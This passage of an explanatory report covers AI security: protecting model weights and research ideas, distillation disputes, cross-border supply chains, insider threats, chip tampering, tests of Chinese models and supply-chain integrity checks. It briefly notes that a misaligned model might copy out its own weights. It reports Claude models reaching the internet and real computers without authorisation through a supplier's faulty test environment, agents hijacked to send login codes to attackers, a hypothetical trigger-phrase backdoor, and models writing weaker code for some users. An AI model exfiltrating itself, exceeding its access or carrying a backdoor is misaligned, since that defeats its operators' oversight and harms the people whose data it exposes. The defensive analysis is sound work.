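- **People:** Two authorised people must be present in a protected room at all times, and critical operations on the weights need two approvals. The draft questions whether private companies can vet staff well enough without help from a government.
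- **Chips:** AI processors should protect their own memory even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell processors still rely partly on that computer's main processor for this, and the security promises for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks.

A company cannot add most of these features quickly. It has to include shielding when it constructs the building, and influence a chip's design years before the chip goes on sale. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It plans to complete the slow preparations early, so that a developer could switch to full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an earlier description by the SL5 Task Force, gives a range of three to six months and warns that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research.

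A completely isolated network seems incompatible with selling access to a model over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company that uses its models for internal research, which they expect to become more valuable than serving customers. For models that customers also use, RAND recommended developing special hardware that would answer requests without exposing the weights. Until such hardware exists, a company could isolate its newest internal model and sell access to an older one under weaker protection.

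The draft also acknowledges that a misaligned model might try to copy its own weights out of the company. Isolation and limits on outgoing data would hinder this as well, but the first version has no measures specifically for that threat.

### Why research ideas are harder to protect

A rival that learns how a developer trained its model can build a similar one without taking the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, which it defines as techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems.

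Such ideas can save a great deal of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that pace, a competitor two years behind in its methods could get the same result with about an eighth of the computing power it needs now, if it learned all the important improvements and could apply them.

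Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to stop ideas from leaking, because an engineer can explain a useful idea in a few sentences, and the same idea may appear in code, documents, chat messages and many employees' memories. Researchers have identified 44 ways in which ideas can leak. Experts they consulted considered human sources a highly feasible route even for the weakest class of attacker. Some employees accidentally reveal secrets in casual conversation or at conferences.

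The main defence is compartmentalisation, or giving each person only the information their work requires. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times article, describes how OpenAI did this while developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry. Employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI also kept much of its technology on isolated computers, required fingerprint scans for some rooms, and blocked all internet connections except those it had specifically approved.

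Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for ideas, parallel to those for weights. The lowest two are mostly good practice that many developers may already follow. The third adds formal classification of information, separated networks and an insider-threat programme. The highest two might require shielded offices, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

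A company can reasonably choose a higher level of security for its weights than for its ideas, since it can store weights in a few places without stopping researchers from talking to one another. But protecting ideas also requires protecting the weights adequately, because someone who has the weights can learn some of the methods used to produce them. Mathur says Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure environments to protect its methods.

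### Who pays for stronger security

Rosen says better protection would require companies to isolate systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. All of these measures slow research. A researcher may have to wait for approval before running new code, or repeat work that a colleague in another group has already done. Supplier controls can also delay purchases of new equipment.

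A company that accepts this slowdown alone may fall behind its competitors. If leading companies are only a few months apart, six weeks is a noticeable share of the lead. Anthropic now also has to answer to shareholders. It announced its delay 11 days after a stock-market debut that raised a record $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company also does not bear all the harm from a theft. If criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the harm, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security.

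Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that one company's example can still influence the others. He says that Anthropic's responsible practices attract recruits, and that competitors become more interested in those practices when candidates reject their offers. This may work for measures that are easy to adopt and that recruits like. It seems less likely to work for SL5, whose main drawbacks are slower research and much closer supervision of staff.

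Amodei also calls for legislation that would apply to all frontier developers. Johnson interprets the essay to mean that Anthropic does not intend to let competitors overtake it indefinitely and hopes its pause will persuade others to support a wider pause. A common requirement would weaken the commercial argument against security in the countries that adopt it, but developers there would still fear falling behind those elsewhere.

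The task force's approach avoids part of the conflict. Building shielded rooms and working with chip companies costs money but need not slow today's researchers. The most disruptive rules can wait until a model justifies them. Deciding when to apply those rules would be difficult, because a company that waits until a model has proved dangerous may already have exposed its weights to attackers for months.

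### How distillation copies a model's abilities

Even perfect protection of the weights leaves the model's answers available to customers. In distillation, the model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. The process has five steps:

1. The developer writes or generates prompts that cover the abilities it wants, such as programming or solving mathematics problems.
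2. It sends the prompts to the teacher, often through an API, and saves the answers.
3. It removes poor answers, for example by running the code or checking the mathematics.
4. It trains the student to give the teacher's answers to the same prompts.
5. It tests the student and collects more answers in areas where the student is still weak.

The fourth step works like pretraining, except that the student learns to predict the teacher's answers instead of text from the web. A common measure of the student's error is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the teacher's token:

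error = −ln(probability of the teacher's token)

If the student model gives the correct next token a probability of 10%, the error is about 2.3. If training raises the probability to 80%, the error falls to about 0.22. Software repeats this training over all the saved answers, so the student learns general patterns as well as particular sentences.

An API that also reports probabilities gives the student model more to learn from. Suppose the teacher model assigns one word a probability of 60% and another 40%. A written answer contains only one of them, whereas the probabilities show that both were reasonable and how much more likely the first was. A provider can make distillation less efficient by withholding the probabilities, but this makes the API less useful to customers who use them to judge how certain the model is.

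The student does not receive the teacher's weights, so it needs its own capable base model and enough computing power for the training. It also tends to learn best what the prompts cover. Distillation therefore cannot replace all the work of building a frontier model, but it can save much of the cost of producing good examples, especially for difficult problems where human experts would charge a lot.

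Buying a model's answers to train a student model is cheap for a company that already has a base model. In a rough calculation, 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, would cost $240,000, before the cost of prompts and training. GPT-4's estimated training cost was more than 300 times as much, though this comparison leaves out the cost of the student's base model.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

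In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued an advisory on distillation that named six Chinese firms. The US government was treating distillation as a security matter, whereas AI companies had mostly presented it as a violation of their rules.

OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of improperly copying its models through distillation after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI then added protections against the practice, according to Babel. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the three developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total.

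These numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the developers it accuses. Anthropic can see the accounts, payments and prompts, but outsiders cannot check how it linked them to particular firms. The volumes also do not show how much the student models improved. A hundred thousand carefully chosen answers to difficult problems could improve a model more than millions of routine ones, so DeepSeek's smaller number does not necessarily mean it gained least.

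Whether distillation amounts to theft depends partly on how the student model's developer obtained the teacher model's answers. The argument for calling it theft is that the developer uses expensive research to compete with the company that paid for it. Using false identities and large networks of accounts suggests that the developer knew the provider would refuse to sell to them. Distillation can also cause harm beyond lost sales, because a student model may acquire the teacher's dangerous skills without its safeguards.

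Copying a model through its outputs is often more precisely described as a breach of terms than as theft. The customer pays for the answers but violates a rule against using them to train a competitor. The provider still has its model, and nobody breaks into a computer. The provider can close the account or sue, but enforcing a contract against a company in another country may be difficult.

Others see distillation as ordinary practice. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some open-weight licences let anyone do the same. Leading developers also trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. These practices weaken the general claim that learning from someone else's output is theft, but they do not excuse using fake accounts or stolen credentials.

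For security, how distillation differs from weight theft matters more than what it is called. A thief with the weights has the complete model and no longer needs its developer. Someone who distils a model gets a partial imitation and must keep querying the original, which gives the provider repeated chances to detect and stop them. A company that treats the two as the same offence could spend heavily on screening customers while leaving the weights poorly protected.

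### What detection and rate limits can do

RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on requests per credential. This makes it harder to collect a large dataset through one account but is much less effective against thousands of accounts. Anthropic's figures of 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts work out to an average of about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in ordinary work. Even with a limit of 100 exchanges per account per day, those accounts could have collected all 16 million in a week.

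Providers therefore have to look for connections between accounts. Shared payment details, similar prompts and coordinated requests can reveal that many accounts belong to one customer. Providers can also look for unusual content, such as a long series of questions that covers a subject systematically and asks for detailed reasoning each time. But companies that test models or generate training data for permitted uses may send similar requests, so a provider that blocks every suspicious pattern will lose some legitimate customers.

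Stricter identity checks make accounts harder to create, but resellers can hide the final customer, and stolen accounts have already passed the checks. Providers can also show a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. This withholds valuable training material but makes it harder for honest users to find out why an answer is wrong. The final answers are still useful for distillation, and a provider cannot sell its service without showing them.

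Fast detection matters more here than it does for a limit on copying weights, because every batch of answers can improve a student, while an incomplete set of weights is probably of little use. A provider that detects a campaign after 13 million exchanges can prevent further collection, but it cannot take back the answers it has already sent. The most realistic aim is to make large-scale collection slow and expensive enough that the student falls further behind with each new release of the teacher.

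## Suppliers, staff and operators in different countries

Model providers, like others, struggle to enforce their rights abroad. A poisoned dataset or malicious package works the same way wherever its victim is, but suppliers' locations affect who can investigate and punish an attack and which governments can interfere with the service.

### What a border changes

Within one country, a regulator can often demand documents from a supplier or send inspectors. If the supplier is abroad, the regulator usually has to ask a foreign authority for help, and the operator can rely only on its contract. In *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Melina Beykou writes that buyers in this position often lack the bargaining power to demand information about a product's components, and that suppliers can reasonably reply that they are only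 one link in a long chain. She adds that regulators struggle to set requirements they can enforce across borders. Buyers therefore often trust components that nobody has checked.

Information about software flaws can also be slow to reach other countries. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, used to publish a list of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, which the company said were already public. It has since removed the list and says it will publish future findings through state databases, according to Colville in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. A foreign company whose software contains such a flaw may now learn of it after the Chinese authorities do. Chinese rules also require companies to report serious incidents to the state but not to the public. Colville notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal requirement to disclose incidents publicly either.

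More than one government may be able to demand the same data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can order a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data that it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The country where the servers are located may also be able to demand the data. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Encryption protects customers' questions to a hosted model less well than it protects stored files, because the model normally has to process the questions in readable form.

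### An assistant built in six countries

Suppose the bank with the AI assistant is in Germany. It uses an open-weight model from China, which a contractor has fine-tuned on examples labelled in Kenya. The model runs in a US cloud provider's data centre in Malaysia, on chips that a US company designed and a Taiwanese company made.

| Part | Who has direct power over it | Where responsibility is unclear |
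|---|---|---|
| Chips (United States and Taiwan) | The US government, through export licences | The bank has no contract with the designer or the manufacturer and cannot inspect a finished chip |
| Cloud (Malaysia, US provider) | Malaysian authorities over the building, US authorities over the provider | Who has to tell the bank if a government demands its data |
| Base model (China) | Chinese authorities over the developer | Whether anyone is liable for a backdoor in a free download |
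| Annotators (Kenya) | Kenyan courts, and the contractor that hired them | Who checks the annotators' work and identities |
| Operator (Germany) | German regulators and courts | How far the bank must answer for faults it could not have found |

Suppose the assistant starts revealing other customers' records whenever a question contains a certain phrase. The bank can compare the hash of the model in the data centre with that of its own copy. If they match, nobody altered the weights after delivery. The contractor can then fine-tune the base model again without the Kenyan examples. If the behaviour disappears, those examples are the likely cause. If it remains, the base model is the likely cause, but the bank does not know whether the developer planted the backdoor or collected poisoned text from the web. Only the developer has the training data, and a German court would find it hard to make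 a Chinese company produce them. The bank's customers will complain to the bank, which may have to pay for a fault that began elsewhere.

### The unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

Contractors often need access to a developer's systems to label data or test models. In April 2026 such access let outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, and had been using the model regularly. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

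One of them had permission to use Anthropic's models and testing software because of contract work for another company. The group then guessed the new model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that details of this format had leaked in the breach of Mercor, which began with the compromised version of LiteLLM. A tampered security scanner had thus contributed, through two other organisations, to the exposure of a restricted model. Different groups carried out the steps, and probably none of them planned the whole sequence.

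Anthropic's systems should have checked whether this contractor was entitled to use this particular model, so that correctly guessing its location would not have been enough to gain access. The person also told Bloomberg that the group could reach many other unreleased Anthropic models, which suggests that the permission was much broader than the work required.

The group used the model but did not obtain its weights. An unnamed member said the group avoided hacking tasks and built simple websites so that Anthropic would not notice them, but that member had an interest in making the access sound harmless. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond a supplier's environment or affected its own systems.

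About 40 companies had authorised access to Anthropic's model Mythos, and probably thousands of people within them. David Lindner, a security chief quoted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), considers a leak from a group of that size nearly inevitable. The supplier formula supports his view, giving about an 86% chance of at least one leak if 2,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of misusing or losing their access. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but he inferred this from how easily hobbyists got in.

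Suppliers can also cause harm by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which a fault in an outside company's test environment let Claude models reach the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to real computers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that models without safeguards, which developers use in such tests, need stronger protection than the public versions. If that protection fails at a supplier abroad, the developer can close accounts and end the contract, but it may need a foreign court's help to examine the supplier's computers.

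### False identities and claims of spies

North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. The worker typically applies for a remote job with a stolen or borrowed identity. A helper in the employer's country receives the company laptop and keeps it online, so the worker appears to be there. Some workers also steal data. According to Kutscher's summary of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median time before anyone noticed was 122 days in these cases and in espionage cases, compared with 14 days for all intrusions.

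In the earlier example of a limit on outgoing data, copying a 2-terabyte model took about 116 days, so an impostor with access to the weights could finish the theft within the median time before discovery. Few impostors are likely to have such access. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so if they discover an impostor on day 122, they can no longer see what happened in the first 32 days.

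An ordinary background check may find nothing, because the real owner of the identity has a clean record. It is more useful to meet new staff in person and deliver equipment only to people with verified identities, but these steps make remote hiring less convenient. Police in the employer's country usually cannot arrest the worker, so they pursue the helpers. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for running such a laptop operation. According to the US Justice Department, it had helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies.

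Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, told a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies already work at leading AI developers. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, which reported the remark, includes no evidence for the claim. A US jury did convict a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage in January 2026 for copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems.

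Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 amid allegations about Alice Huang, who was a top executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and had personal ties to him. Some US officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, but the US Justice Department had not reached a conclusion and Beijing denied the allegation, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026). Review Nepal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid U.S. Scrutiny Over Chip Export Controls* reports that Nvidia's board found no evidence that anyone had compromised company secrets.

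### Tampering with chips and equipment

An attacker could alter a chip's design, change the chip at the factory, open a shipment on its way to the customer, or replace the firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a device). Each of these could happen in a different country from the one where the equipment will run.

In 2016 a team at the University of Michigan showed that a hidden change to a chip can work as an attack. They made a processor with a tiny extra circuit that stored electric charge. A program could charge the circuit by repeating an unusual series of instructions, and the circuit then gave that program full control of the processor. Ordinary tests were very unlikely to trigger it.

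Staff of the US National Security Agency have intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed surveillance devices and sent the packages on to customers, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

Spies can also take over equipment after delivery. Kutscher describes malware called BRICKSTORM, which espionage groups put on network appliances such as those that manage remote connections. These devices have little storage and cannot run normal security tools. Some infections lasted nearly 400 days and survived restarts and standard clean-ups. Attackers who control an appliance can also read unencrypted passwords that pass through it. Mandiant recommends sending the devices' logs to central storage and keeping them there well beyond 90 days.

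Other accusations remain unproven. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards from the US company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in its H20 processor. Nvidia denied building one.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker tampering with an AI processor before delivery, but few buyers could detect such tampering. Attackers also usually have easier options, such as using a stolen password or exploiting a flaw in an appliance. For most operators, the more practical concern is who has physical access to the machines. An operator that rents computers abroad has to trust the staff and authorities there, because the chip makers' security guarantees do not cover physical attacks.

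### What tests of Chinese open-weight models have found

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Tests of their security give mixed results, partly because "security" covers several different things.

Outsiders might hijack an agent built on the model. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible to this than leading US models. In its tests, DeepSeek R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to an attacker 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own computers, so DeepSeek's online service did not affect the result. CAISI judged a newer model, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, potentially more robust against hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight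 models it had evaluated, but the attacks that Kurakin and colleagues tried on its successor, GLM-5.3, almost always succeeded.

A model might also write worse code for some users than for others. The US consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested five models for this in May 2026, running more than 2,800 trials that produced about 460,000 lines of code. In one test, the researchers asked each model to build an internal administration page, once for an unspecified user and once for a US government agency. They also asked for code on subjects politically sensitive in China. The results below come from Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026).

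| Model | Security flaws when the user seemed to work for the US government | Refusals on sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | About 130% more | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | A smaller increase | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | A smaller increase | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No increase reported, and the lowest overall flaw score of the five | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | Fewer | 2% |

Booz Allen found no proof of backdoors or deliberate sabotage and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. A model might write worse code because of what it learned about certain subjects in training, without anyone intending it. Booz Allen also works extensively for the US government, which wants to reduce the use of Chinese AI. But the good result for Kimi K2.5 makes simple bias less likely to be the explanation and shows that a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing it. An operator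 can repeat the comparison on its own tasks, leave its identity out of its requests, and check generated code for flaws whichever model wrote it.

A third kind of finding concerns misuse. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its hacking tasks and completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Such a model is more dangerous to the people its users might attack than to a bank that runs it. It can even help defenders, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to help with its forensic work.

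### Downloading a model or using a foreign service

A hosted service receives every question and document a customer submits, whereas downloading a model's weights does not by itself send data to the developer. A safe file format and a ban on remote code also keep the developer from running code on the operator's computers.

| Exposure | Foreign model on the operator's own computers | Foreign hosted service |
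|---|---|---|
| Questions and documents | Stay with the operator | Go to the provider, which its government may order to hand them over |
| Changes to the model | Happen only when the operator installs a new version | Can happen without notice |
| Loss of access | The operator keeps its copy | The provider or a government can end the service |
| Backdoors, bias and weak code | Remain | Remain |
| Repairs | The operator has to install them | The provider can make them for everyone |

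Running a model locally can therefore be safer than using a service from the same developer, provided the operator can secure its own computers. The operator also has to control the model's tools, because a hijacked agent on a local machine can still send data abroad if it has an internet connection.

The operator could also rent the same open-weight model from a cloud provider in its own country and avoid buying hardware. Cost is a large part of these models' appeal. ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* quotes Sai Molige of the security company Forescout, who says such models cost 60–90% less to run. The operator should probably spend some of that saving on testing them.

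### How a US order shut off two models

A government order can cut off customers' access to a hosted model, as happened on 12 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a US order to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

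*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government had learned of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to CNN, Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government had told the company about the technique only verbally, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right.

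On 26 June the government agreed to let certain US organisations regain access to Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring general access the next day, 19 days after the order. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

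The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) advised companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their AI users and how they would keep working if they lost access to a model. Few online services collect reliable information about nationality, which helps explain why an order about foreigners also cut off Americans. A contract offers limited protection against such an order. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would challenge certain government orders in court, but customers may still lose service before the court rules.

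### The limit on remote use of chips

US rules had long restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted such rentals. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that gives a company from China or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability that it will happen.

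The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, close to TechCrunch's figure of 750, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

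This limit hinders the training of large models much more than the use of stolen ones. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 chips. A thief could run up to 30 copies without reaching the limit. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, but a company that rents 700 chips in each of several unconnected ones would apparently stay below the limit. Splitting the chips this way would work better for answering many separate questions than for a single large training run.

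The rule also affects other customers of the same data centres. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future chip supplies. If the German bank's host in Malaysia also serves a large Chinese company, the bank could be unable to expand its own service. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, with an exception for US companies that meet reporting requirements. Exporters must also keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

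Enforcement depends on other governments and on honest paperwork. US investigators have examined whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain restricted Nvidia chips, which the company denies. Singapore separately investigated Alice Huang over servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its powers.

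### The costs of vetting and domestic sourcing

Coxon wants mandatory background checks at AI developers and perhaps hiring rules like those of the aerospace industry. Checks on individuals can uncover false identities, debts or undisclosed ties, but they take time and do little to predict what a person will do after being hired. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff how stricter security would affect their work, and offering support such as counselling and flexible working. Developers that ignore this advice may lose the people they need to carry out the security measures.

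Restrictions by nationality are simpler but don't match the threat well. North Korean workers often pose as citizens of the country where they apply, so a rule that relies on their documents would let them in. Foreign agencies can also recruit citizens. A ban would exclude many trustworthy researchers, including people who already maintain a developer's security.

Domestic suppliers are easier to inspect and sue. Booz Allen recommends that the US government block Chinese models by default in its own systems and in critical infrastructure. Blocking a product is easier before it becomes common. Removing equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from US telecommunications networks has cost billions of dollars. China already has a similar barrier, since no leading US model has the official approval it needs to operate there.

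But domestic suppliers are not necessarily secure. Mercor and the company behind LiteLLM are both American, so buying only from US companies would not have protected Anthropic from the leak that helped expose Mythos. Smaller countries also have few domestic suppliers. A group of British companies plans to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model, but will probably still need foreign chips.

### What restrictions do to defenders abroad

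Restricting the strongest models can give a head start only to defenders who have access to them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the June order showed allies that the US government could cut off their access to a model overnight. When the government relaxed the order, it restored access for selected US organisations first, so security teams elsewhere had to wait even if Anthropic had already approved them.

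The 19-day interruption did not affect attackers who used open-weight models. If such models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, the interruption used up about 9–16% of the defenders' lead. A longer order could have eliminated that lead for defenders abroad, whose software may also run in the United States.

Such orders may also push other countries towards the models that the US government wants them to avoid. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on the Chinese model family Qwen, and RUSI expects more countries to rely on open-weight models if access to closed ones becomes a matter of US national security. RUSI accepts good reasons for granting different levels of access, such as the ability to vet experts. It mainly objects that companies and governments decide case by case, without published criteria or a way to appeal.

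Granting access based on a security team's work and record, whatever country it is in, would avoid much of this harm. This would require more vetting than a rule based on nationality, and a government would still have to trust checks done abroad. Until such a system exists, operators outside the United States have a further reason to follow Hugging Face's advice and keep a tested open-weight model on their own computers, because no foreign government can switch it off. That model may be weaker than the one they lose.

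## Checking components and repairing faults faster

An operator usually cannot inspect a foreign supplier's premises, but it can check the files it receives. A signature helps the operator check who approved a file, a provenance record shows how the file was built, and an inventory lists what the operator is running. None of these detects malicious behaviour, so operators also need ways to limit the damage from a bad component and to repair flaws quickly.

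### How a digital signature works

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and changing one character of the file changes about half of those bits. The publisher then combines the hash with a secret private key to produce the signature. The user's software hashes the downloaded file and uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature matches this hash.

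In RSA, one of the older methods, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. Here "mod n" means the remainder after division by n:

signature = hash^d mod n

The file passes the check if signature^e mod n = hash

In a small example of an RSA signature, the public key is n = 33 and e = 3, the private key is d = 7, and the file's hash is 4. The signature is 16, the remainder when 4^7 (16,384) is divided by 33. Anyone can check it with the public key, because 16^3 is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. If an attacker alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches. Signing the new hash requires d, which is easy to calculate for anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11. In real keys, n has more than 600 digits, so factoring it is impractical with publicly known methods and today's computers.

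A model usually consists of several files, so the publisher should sign a list of all their hashes. Otherwise an attacker could leave the weights alone and replace the configuration file. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends signing checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, and verifying them before the next stage. This would reveal an insider's changes to a stored checkpoint, unless the insider could also use the signing key.

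Signatures catch changes made after signing, such as tampering on a model hub or during a download, but not poison or malicious code that was already in the file. The user also has to know whose key to expect. For example, the impostor that copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed its files correctly with its own key. An attacker who controls a download site can also offer an old version with a known flaw, and its signature will still be valid.

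### What a provenance record adds

A provenance record typically lists the source repository, the exact version of the code, the build system and the hash of the finished file. The build system usually signs the record, which makes it harder for a developer to falsify. SLSA, a widely used framework for such records, grades them by how far a user can trust them. Level 1 requires only a record, and level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to separate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the code it is building.

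These records work well against a thief who steals a publishing token and uploads a package from another computer, because that package has no valid record from the project's pipeline. An installer that requires one would reject it.

A valid record shows which pipeline built a file, but the pipeline may still have been compromised. TanStack's malicious packages had valid records. In the October attack on LiteLLM, a record of where the code came from could have exposed the lookalike repository if a program had compared its name with the correct one. But some records name only the repository that holds the pipeline's instructions, which may not be where the code came from.

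Models are harder to document. Cesarano and Monperrus find that existing record formats cannot represent the ancestry of a model with several parents. They also describe dependencies that no tool enforces. The bank's document search, for example, works properly only with the model that built its index. If someone updates that model but not the index, every file can pass its checks even though the assistant's answers get worse.

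The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a training data manifest that lists each source and its version, origin, hash, token count and any processing. It also advises developers to protect the record of how they mix their sources. For example, a developer might take 80% of its text from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An attacker who raised the forum share to 20% could change the model without editing any documents.

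### What an inventory of AI components lists

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the components in an AI system. For the bank's assistant, it would list the model's name, version, hash and parent model, the fine-tuning data and its supplier, every software package with its exact version, and any outside services. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, now have fields for models and datasets.

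An inventory is most useful after someone discovers a problem. After the October attack on LiteLLM, victims had only a few hours to replace their stolen cloud keys. With a searchable inventory, a company could have found its affected systems in minutes instead of having to examine its computers one by one.

The inventory does not block attacks, and it is only as complete as the information suppliers provide. Many developers do not disclose their training data, and the provider of a hosted model can change it without notice. A system with thousands of packages also needs software to produce a new inventory with every build, because a list compiled by hand would soon be out of date.

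| Measure | Attacks it can catch | Attacks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Changes to a file after signing; impostors, if the user knows the right key | A dishonest publisher, a stolen key, poison already in the file |
| Provenance record | Packages built outside the expected pipeline | A compromised pipeline, malicious code in the approved source |
| Inventory | None directly, but it helps find affected systems | Components that a supplier did not disclose, flaws nobody knows about |

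Adoption of signing is patchy. PyPI reported in its review of 2025 that 17% of uploads came with a signed attestation, its form of provenance record. Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue that year, but there seems to be no comparable figure for models in general. Signatures also help only people who check them, and Nguyen and colleagues found no signature checks among the common patterns in code that loads flagged models.

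### Credentials and build systems that limit the damage

Short-lived credentials expire automatically, often within an hour. If a thief takes four hours to sort through stolen data, any one-hour credential in it will have expired. Short-lived credentials help less against malware inside the pipeline, which can use them immediately, as it did at TanStack.

Narrow permissions limit what the thief can do in that hour. Unlike the token LiteLLM gave its AI agents, a token that can only propose changes to one repository cannot publish a package or read other engineers' tokens. Narrower tokens take more work to set up, and teams often grant broad access to avoid interruptions.

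When a long-lived key is exposed, staff need to revoke it promptly and then test that it no longer works. At LiteLLM, trying to log in with the exposed master key would have shown within seconds that it still worked. Automating this test is especially useful after a large theft, when staff may have hundreds of keys to replace.

An isolated build system runs each build on a temporary machine with no files from earlier builds and no open internet connection. It accepts only dependencies that match hashes chosen in advance, and a separate machine signs the result. This design would have blocked the shared storage that the TanStack attacker used and the automatic installation of the newest Trivy that led to LiteLLM's first compromise. It does not stop malicious code that a maintainer has approved. Building the same package on two independent systems and comparing the hashes is a stronger check,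 but this is impractical for a trained model.

### Waiting before installing new versions

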